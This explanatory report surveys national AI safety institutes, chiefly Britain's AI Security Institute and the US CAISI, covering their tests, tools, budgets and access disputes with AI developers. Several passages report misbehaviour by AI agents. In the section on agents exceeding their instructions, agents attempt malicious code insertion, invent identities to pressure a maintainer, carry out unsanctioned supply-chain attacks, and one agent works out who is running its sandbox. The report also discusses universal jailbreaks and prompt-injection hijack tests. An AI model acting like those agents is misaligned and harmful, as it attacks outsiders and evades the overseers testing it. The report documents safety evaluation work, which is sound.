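The institute's advice can also be much broader than a test result. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to Burnham about AI systems that help to build their successors, and the institute published the letter as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the directors saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, a forecast that they called highly uncertain and that no test could have confirmed.

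### Inspect

In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, a free program it wrote to handle the routine work that every evaluation requires. Inspect sends the task to the model, lets it use tools, records its actions and scores the outcome. It can handle conversations with many turns and use a second model to grade the answers.

The institute has since added to Inspect, its software for testing AI models. It released dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 and a kit for building sandboxes, the closed computer environments in which testers run AI agents, in August 2025. Another tool, Inspect Scout, helps researchers search the records of a test, which can be too long for a person to read in full.

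*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. They think it could become the standard for public bodies, testing firms and AI companies, which would lower costs for new testers. Shared software makes it easier to repeat someone else's test, but it does not make all results comparable, because two teams can use Inspect with different tasks or token limits and get different answers.

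### The 32-step network attack

The institute's best-known test is a cyber range called "The Last Ones". It simulates a company's network and divides an attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish the attack. Unlike a capture-the-flag challenge, the range tests whether a model can sustain a long operation and use what it learns at one step in the next.

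The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could do before April 2025.

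The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial part.

The institute published new results the following month. A later version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. With three successes, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Mythos Preview's apparent improvement from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be partly luck. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

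These results are also limited evidence of how the model would perform in a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody defends the simulated network, it lacks common security tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The researchers plan to add active defenders to later ranges.

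Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* sets out sceptics' case against the alarm over Mythos, noting that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. But the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, since attackers may need time to learn how to use a new model and companies do not always disclose attacks.

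Other developers may soon offer similar abilities without the same restrictions. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Open models had caught up only with models released before Mythos Preview, so it is unclear whether they will match it as quickly.

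### Agents that exceeded their instructions

By autumn 2026 the institute was also studying what models would do without permission. In late September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models did. These attacks target software that other organisations rely on. The 32-step range cannot measure this tendency because testers tell the model to attack.

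In early August, the institute disclosed that during a routine test in its own laboratory, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agents had also invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, according to Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

The institute, which tests for dangerous abilities, had thus exposed outsiders to them. A milder warning had come in April when, despite countermeasures, an agent in one of its sandboxes worked out which organisation was running it. The institute changed its security arrangements after the August disclosure, but acknowledged on 1 October that work remained. Three weeks later it published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

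### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The institute has published the combined results of its first two years of testing in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which appeared in December 2025. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, it relies on the institute's own measurements, but it does not recommend policies either. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives the main findings:

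- Models completed about 50 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from under 9 per cent in 2023.
- They completed software tasks that take a person an hour more than 40 per cent of the time, up from below 5 per cent two years earlier.
- They outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of knowledge in biology and chemistry, and they helped non-experts with laboratory work that would otherwise have been out of reach.
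- Every system had safeguards that the institute could get around, but doing so had become harder.

The evidence that safeguards have improved comes from the institute's search for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Its experts needed minutes to find one for an earlier model and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. Some developers protected their models much better than others. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours an expert needs may not be a good guide to how long a safeguard will last.

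Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that models showed signs of being able to act autonomously only in tightly controlled experiments, and that none behaved harmfully spontaneously. Eight months later, the institute had to disclose the incident at its own laboratory.

The finding on cyber progress went out of date even faster. The report estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. To calculate this, the institute uses its measurements of how long tasks take people to find the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, such as 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, these were tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The institute then fits a curve to the best models' results over time.

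In February 2026 the institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, which raised the implied growth from a little under threefold a year to almost sixfold. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even this faster trend.

By that point the test had few tasks that were still difficult for the best models. Only six took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. The institute can therefore be fairly confident that progress is fast, but it has no precise figure for the newest models.

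### Research grants

The institute also funds outside researchers, with more than £15 million for grants. In October 2024 it invited applications for up to £200,000 each to study the safety of AI in wider society, and it announced 20 recipients the following April. A larger programme, the Alignment Project, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026, by which time it had £27 million, some of it from partner organisations.

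Grants let the institute support research in areas where it has no specialists, and the results may remain useful even if companies stop sharing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue, however, that the institute should not become a research funder, because this could overstretch its technical staff. It is too early to judge the Alignment Project by its results, since the first projects are less than a year old.

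### The access dispute of autumn 2026

The institute depends on companies' goodwill, which it seemed to have for most of 2026. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company had given the model to American testers but not to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) notes that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Unnamed British officials saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

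The leader of the Liberal Democrats asked Burnham about the report in Parliament on 9 September. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. At least one company, OpenAI, was therefore still sharing its most powerful model with the institute.

Liam Byrne, who chairs Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date when members would be away, according to Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. His complaint was about the committee's inquiry into AI and work, but the delay also mattered for oversight, because Parliament can question the institute about its methods and its relations with companies.

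De Zoete wrote to Byrne about the missing model that month. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that the institute still tested a range of important models and spoke to Anthropic and other companies every day.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to CNA. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the official called it existing policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

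The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the decision. It also claimed that Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The next day, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that he credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping to secure the breakthrough.

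The evidence for these events varies in strength. De Zoete confirmed in writing that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, and Narayan confirmed publicly that it was testing new models in October. The evidence for the White House request comes from two unnamed sources cited by Politico and an unnamed British official who confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Neither the White House nor the two companies confirmed it. The evidence for the reversal comes mainly from the Telegraph's report. Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

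It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Mint wrote that the company appeared to have followed the request, and LBC reported that the request had led to the decision. But Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, and the company may have had its own reasons for keeping the model in the United States.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the reports in Politico and the Telegraph. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 forty days before the Telegraph's report, and nobody has confirmed that the institute later received it. Narayan did not say whether the institute had tested Claude Opus 5.5 or the two models that OpenAI launched on 22 September. The only model he named came from Google, which was not part of the reported request. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never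 confirmed any wider loss of access.

Narayan himself did not promise that access would last, and warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law could require companies to submit models they wanted to sell in the UK. Such a law would be harder to enforce for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. Companies might also respond by launching later in Britain.

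Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help British testing firms grow and do more research on how to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. Burnham has already given it one task of this kind, publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The institute can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission, as it did in July, but only after their release.

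## What became of the US institute announced at Bletchley?

The US institute still exists, but it has changed its name twice, lost two directors in 2026 and published few tests of AI models since the summer of 2026. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce.

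### Inside the standards agency

NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards, most of which companies adopt voluntarily, so it was a suitable place for an institute that would test AI without regulating it. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the Bletchley summit, might have led to a similar body anyway. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly became the first director in February 2024, and the institute received its first budget, $10 million, in March. By December more than 280 organisations had joined the institute's consortium, through which companies, universities and civil society groups help to develop tests and guidelines.

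In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies promised it access to their major new models before and after release, for the kind of testing that governments and companies had discussed at Bletchley ten months earlier. The institute and the companies also planned joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

The institute and its British counterpart jointly tested two models that year. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. The American team found that the model succeeded 32.5 per cent of the time on a set of public hacking challenges, slightly less often than OpenAI's o1-preview. In most cases, publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards of the version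 that the American team tested.

The second model was OpenAI's o1, which the two institutes tested on hacking, biology and software development. It solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best of the other models. The difference was four challenges, too few to show much on their own. The institutes had limited time with each model and warned that longer testing might reveal more. They published both sets of results after the companies had released the models, so before release the tests could inform only the developers.

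### From safety to standards

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Kelly left the institute the following month. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become CAISI. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research, and confirmed that it would stay within NIST.

The centre's current mission, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for national security risks. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its mission also covers competition with other countries. Staff are to assess the systems of America's adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in them, and resist "burdensome and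 unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

A presentation by NIST (2026) that March listed five priorities:

- supporting the use of AI across the American economy;
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting the secure use of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

None of the five mentions safety, though the last two concern security. The centre could still do much of its earlier testing under this mission, because hacking and biological weapons had been among its subjects from the start. Its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic also continued. Its purpose changed more than its methods, since it had been set up to find out whether models were safe and now also had to help American companies win customers.

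According to NIST, the centre also signed research agreements with the non-profit OpenMined and with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. The second agreement covers evaluations of AI models that federal agencies might use.

### How the centre tests Chinese models

After it was renamed CAISI, the centre focused its published evaluations on Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American models. Two months later, it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

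The most detailed account of its methods is in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is the company that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, and GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that it released on 16 June 2026. The testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. To check that they had set it up correctly, they reproduced the developer's published scores on two tests. They then ran nine capability tests, including these five:

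| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3% | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
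| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 100% |

The size of the gap depends on the test. All four models score above 90 per cent on GPQA Diamond and OTIS-AIME 2025, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out. GLM-5.2 was much weaker at hacking and on PortBench. The centre keeps the PortBench tasks secret so developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the test.

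The centre calculates one overall score using an approach based on item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model at the same time. This lets it compare models that did not all take the same tests. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and level in hacking with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

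The testers also tried to hijack the model while it worked as an agent with emails, calendars and documents, by hiding instructions in this material. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. In tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten hacking tasks that the testers assigned without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

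One objection is that the safeguard tests compared different kinds of product. The American models ran with the filters that their developers provide to the public. The testers ran GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai might use in its online service, and acknowledged that the service could give different results. This choice makes sense for judging misuse, since an attacker can download the model and avoid such filters, but the results are a poorer guide for a business that plans to use Z.ai's service.

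The centre switched off the American models' extra filters for the capability tests, because a refusal would hide what a model can do. The American scores are therefore for versions that ordinary customers cannot use. Scores also depend on the prompt. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, so the centre used that prompt.

The centre also has an interest in the outcome, because part of its job is to promote American AI. However, it said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and reported that the model resisted hijacking well. An evaluator that only wanted to discredit a rival would probably have left these findings out.

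### The joint test of Kimi K3

The partnership with the British institute also continued after the first change of name. The two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and before its planned open-weight release.

The testers used "The Last Ones", the British institute's simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench it scored 32 per cent but never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result the test can record. The strongest models did so for about half of the test's 41 flaws.

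UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot AI hosted the model, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. They also kept the network test's usual token limit, which could lower the score of a model that uses many tokens per step. Small differences in score deserve little weight, since GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench in this assessment and 21.4 per cent in the American one that month.

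### The executive order of June 2026

The centre's position weakened as AI testing became more urgent. Anthropic's Mythos had shown in April that a model could carry out serious cyber attacks, and security officials wanted more control over testing. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to open their most powerful models to federal officials, on a voluntary basis, as much as 30 days ahead of a launch. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

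The order gave the main jobs to other officials. According to a letter to the White House from Budd (2026), a Republican senator, the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyber attacks. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

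Some administration officials thought this gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The centre was also missing from the section on AI threats in a national security memo that the White House published the same week. By October, the centre had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, according to CNA.

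The White House finished that framework by the beginning of August, but CBS News reported in mid-September that it was still confidential. Outsiders therefore could not tell what standards the government was asking companies to meet. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, asked the White House to release the framework. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish test results or even disclose that a test took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

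Companies gave access to their models voluntarily in both 2024 and 2026, but the first institute published its scores and methods. Under the new framework, the public may never learn that a model did badly. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker. It is less clear why the framework's general standards must also be secret. In September, the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from British testers until the Americans had finished.

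### When the public reports stopped

Hindustan Times reported that in early June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to halt its public model assessments while the government implemented the executive order. The Wall Street Journal published the story on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order. The sources were unnamed, but Budd took the report seriously enough to write to Cairncross on 26 June, asking that the centre be allowed to publish. He argued that its findings helped researchers and steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

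The halt was not complete. The centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July. It is dated 8 July but includes a stock market figure from 17 July, so the final version must date from no earlier than 17 July. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July, and the testers updated it on 12 August. Both models are Chinese, which suggests that officials made exceptions for Chinese models or partly lifted the halt.

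In mid-November, NIST listed no newer model evaluation, but it did list the centre's advice on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. ABC News's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore right about evaluations of new models but not about the centre's work as a whole.

Findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models disappeared even from the summer reports. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained on 13 August that the centre had stopped publishing them. The assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on either subject. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study how closely Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points and to publish its findings "as appropriate".

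White House officials also made the centre take down a May announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, according to Hindustan Times. It is unclear whether the underlying agreements remained in force.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. He was out after four days, and accounts of the reason differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cites sources who said the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Hindustan Times reported that the White House asked him to resign, and that some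 officials blamed its feud with Anthropic.

If the second explanation is right, the White House rejected a director because of his former employer. This would make hiring difficult, since many people with the right experience have worked for one of the large developers. The British institute, by contrast, has filled several senior posts from such companies.

Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

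### The third name and the White House

The latest name follows Trump's decision in September 2026 to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Researchers usually use that term for systems that would far outperform people, but the centre does not. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page about the agency's AI work, had its new title by 30 September, and news reports were using the centre's new name by 12 October. On paper, the second renaming changed much less than the first, since the opening sentence of the centre's mission is the same as in 2025 except that "SI" replaces "AI".

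In October, the administration planned to move the three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, according to a report by The Information that CNA relayed. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help run the centre. A White House official instead attributed the move to problems coordinating with the department.

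In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, worried that treating model safety as a national security matter would bring secrecy and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

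Others argue that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. This argument has some merit. In June the centre was a unit within Commerce with no formal part in the new classified tests, while Cairncross had influence over both the tests and the order to stop publishing. Officials who work for him may at least hear about decisions before he makes them. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre could use more resources.

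So far, more evidence supports the critics' view. The reported intervention over Burns, the removal of the companies' announcement and the halt to publication all reduced the centre's independence. None of these events proves that anyone altered a test result, but outsiders have little chance of finding out if the centre doesn't publish. The British institute moved closer to its prime minister in the same year and went on publishing, so an institute can work near the head of government and still publish.

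The centre's place in the rest of Trump's AI policy is also unsettled. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff. A few days earlier, six technology companies had agreed to outside audits. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked what role was left for government testers if companies hired their own.

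The centre has nevertheless kept its office within NIST and many of its methods. It wrote its version of ExploitBench with Inspect, the British institute's software, and the joint test of Kimi K3 used a British cyber range. Its older relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic lasted into 2026. But it has lost directors, and ABC News reported other departures.

### The budget and the House bill

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Congress provided the same amount in each of the two previous years, although AI models had become far more capable and the centre had taken on new tasks. IFP, a Washington research institute, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it would need at least $84 million to do the AI readiness work that Trump's AI Action Plan assigned to it. Kratsios told Congress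 that it was hard to recruit people who could easily earn more at a company.

The centre also has no law establishing it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has proposed one, and the House science committee approved his bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would make the centre permanent and give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032.

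Obernolte himself called this insufficient. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the question to delay the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, would have backed the larger sum, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

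After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would make the centre permanent and override many state AI laws. This could give the centre a second route into law, but it would tie a proposal with bipartisan support to a more disputed one. Either way, Congress would still have to fund the centre each year, so a permanent centre could remain as small as the present one.

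## What did the other governments set up?

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia have each set up an AI safety institute or given the job to existing bodies. The European Commission does this work through its AI Office, which also enforces EU law. Kenya joined the Network without an institute of its own. India has an institute but is not a member.

| Body | Start | Host | New or existing? | Money | Staff | Main output |
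|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | New office that draws on existing bodies | ¥380 million (2024) and ¥8.8 billion (2025) in supplementary budgets | About 30 | Guides to evaluation; free testing tool |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | New label on a centre from 2022 | S$50 million for the whole centre | — | Guidance on testing AI systems |
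| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | New | — | — | Model evaluation; tests of systems that handle images and text |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Federal industry department | New | C$50 million | — | Research grants |
| France's INESIA | January 2025 | Prime minister's office | Coordinates existing bodies | — | — | Guidance on testing with limited resources |
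| European AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | New | €46.5 million to set up | About 60 | Codes of practice; enforcement of the AI Act |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced in 2025 | Federal industry department | New | A$29.9 million | — | — |
| Kenya | No institute | — | — | — | — | — |
| India's AI Safety Institute | Announced in January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission | New hub with existing research bodies | — | — | — |

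A dash marks missing information. The staff figures are rough. The AI Office figure comes from the *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the annual report of Japan's institute, J-AISI. The same report lists about 60 staff at the American centre, while Japan's Cabinet Office, using 2024 figures, lists about half as many.

The institutes in Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada still had "safety" in their names in 2026, unlike the British and American ones. Japan's institute has kept its name even though its mission has changed.

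### The "first wave" of institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes into a "first wave" with three shared features. Each is a technical body inside government, has a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI without being responsible for everything the government does about AI, and has no power to regulate companies.

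Their work centres on evaluations but also includes research, standards and cooperation with other countries. Araujo and colleagues see advantages in the lack of regulatory power. A small expert body can move faster if it avoids the procedures and political disputes that come with binding decisions. Companies may still cooperate because they know the government could introduce stricter rules if they refused.

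In October 2024, Singapore's and Canada's institutes looked similar to the first wave, but there was too little information to be sure. France seemed to put more weight on innovation, and Araujo and colleagues thought it might start a second wave of institutes that would appeal to developing countries. They treated the EU's AI Office as a different kind of body.

This typology relied partly on the institutes' plans. Only the UK had published substantial evaluations by then. The main evidence for Japan was its institute's description of its own role, which said it would not do research and development. Araujo and colleagues expected it to use tests that other institutes had developed. Japan belonged to the first wave because of how its government had set up the institute, even though it did much less testing than the other two.

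Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府, 2026), in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a draft plan for strengthening the institute, sorts the bodies by how they work:

- the UK and the US build up the ability to test models inside government;
- the EU, with France, makes and enforces rules;
- Singapore, Canada and South Korea use open-source software and their research communities to produce practical guidance.

Japan wants to combine the three approaches, with companies and researchers helping to write the tests, the government able to run them, and the institute giving technical advice on new rules where needed. This three-way classification describes the situation in 2026 better than the "first wave" grouping does, because it separates Japan from the two countries that test frontier models themselves. It fits France less well, since INESIA is not a regulator.

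### The AI Office, INESIA and Kenya

The AI Office does much of what an AI safety institute does. It has an AI safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU in the Network. But its remit is much wider than that of the first-wave institutes, because it also promotes the use of AI and regulates it across the EU, with powers those institutes lack.

The difference matters most for access to models. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, or access to it, and fine a developer that refuses. The UK institute had no such power when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The AI Office would be in a stronger position, as long as the developer offered the model in the EU. However, a company may be less open with an office that can fine it than with an advisory institute.

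France set up INESIA in January 2025, without creating a new legal entity, to coordinate bodies that already worked on AI, including the national cybersecurity agency and Inria, a research institute for computer science. INESIA is governmental and technical and has no regulatory powers, so it fits most of the definition of the first wave. Unlike the British institute, which employs its own experts, it relies on experts who work for its member bodies.

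This arrangement answers the common criticism, which Araujo and colleagues also discuss, that AI safety institutes duplicate the work of existing organisations. But a coordinator depends on its members' priorities and procedures. Japan's institute works in a similar way and has had difficulty doing so. In its annual report, the institute describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose participants have different rules for handling information, and says that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

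INESIA has published at least one piece of guidance under its own name. According to AISI, this 2026 guidance is for evaluators with little time, computing power or access. It advises them to first ask who will use the result, for which decision, and what finding would change that decision. They should then run light tests and go further only if these show something worth investigating. The advice suits any government that cannot afford an institute as large as Britain's.

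Kenya does not meet the definition because it has no comparable institute. It could join the Network because other public offices are also admitted. The mission statement published by the Government of Canada in November 2024 describes the members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". Australia joined on the same day as Kenya, although the Australian government did not announce an institute until the following year. Membership alone does not show that a country can test AI models.

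India's government announced an institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme to develop AI. The plan was for a central hub to work with universities and other partners. A few months earlier, Araujo and colleagues had noted that the Indian debate was mostly about health, education and agriculture, though people there also recognised the importance of safety. This is close to the second wave that they thought France might start.

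They had also expected the Network to have trouble deciding whom to admit, and warned that countries left out might feel unfairly treated. If an office from Kenya qualifies, an institute from India presumably would too, though India may prefer to stay out. China is not a member either. A Chinese AI Safety Network brings several organisations together, but in 2024 the government seemed to have little involvement in it.

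### Japan's evaluation guides

Japan's institute, J-AISI, has about 30 staff, some of them part-time. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public research or technology organisations take part in its work, according to J-AISI (2026). Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

Its main products are two guides for companies. The first lists what to check when evaluating the safety of an AI system. The second explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a hostile user might, to find its weaknesses. J-AISI revised both in March 2025. It added material on multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text) to the first guide and detailed procedures from a trial on a prototype to the second.

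Companies still needed expert knowledge to turn the guides into tests, so in September 2025 the institute released a free tool with ready-made test items and data. It also published the source code so that companies could adapt the tool. A month later it brought together about ten companies to suggest improvements. J-AISI has also published guides to data quality, dealing with AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. More than 30 organisations have joined its working group on practical uses such as robotics and health care.

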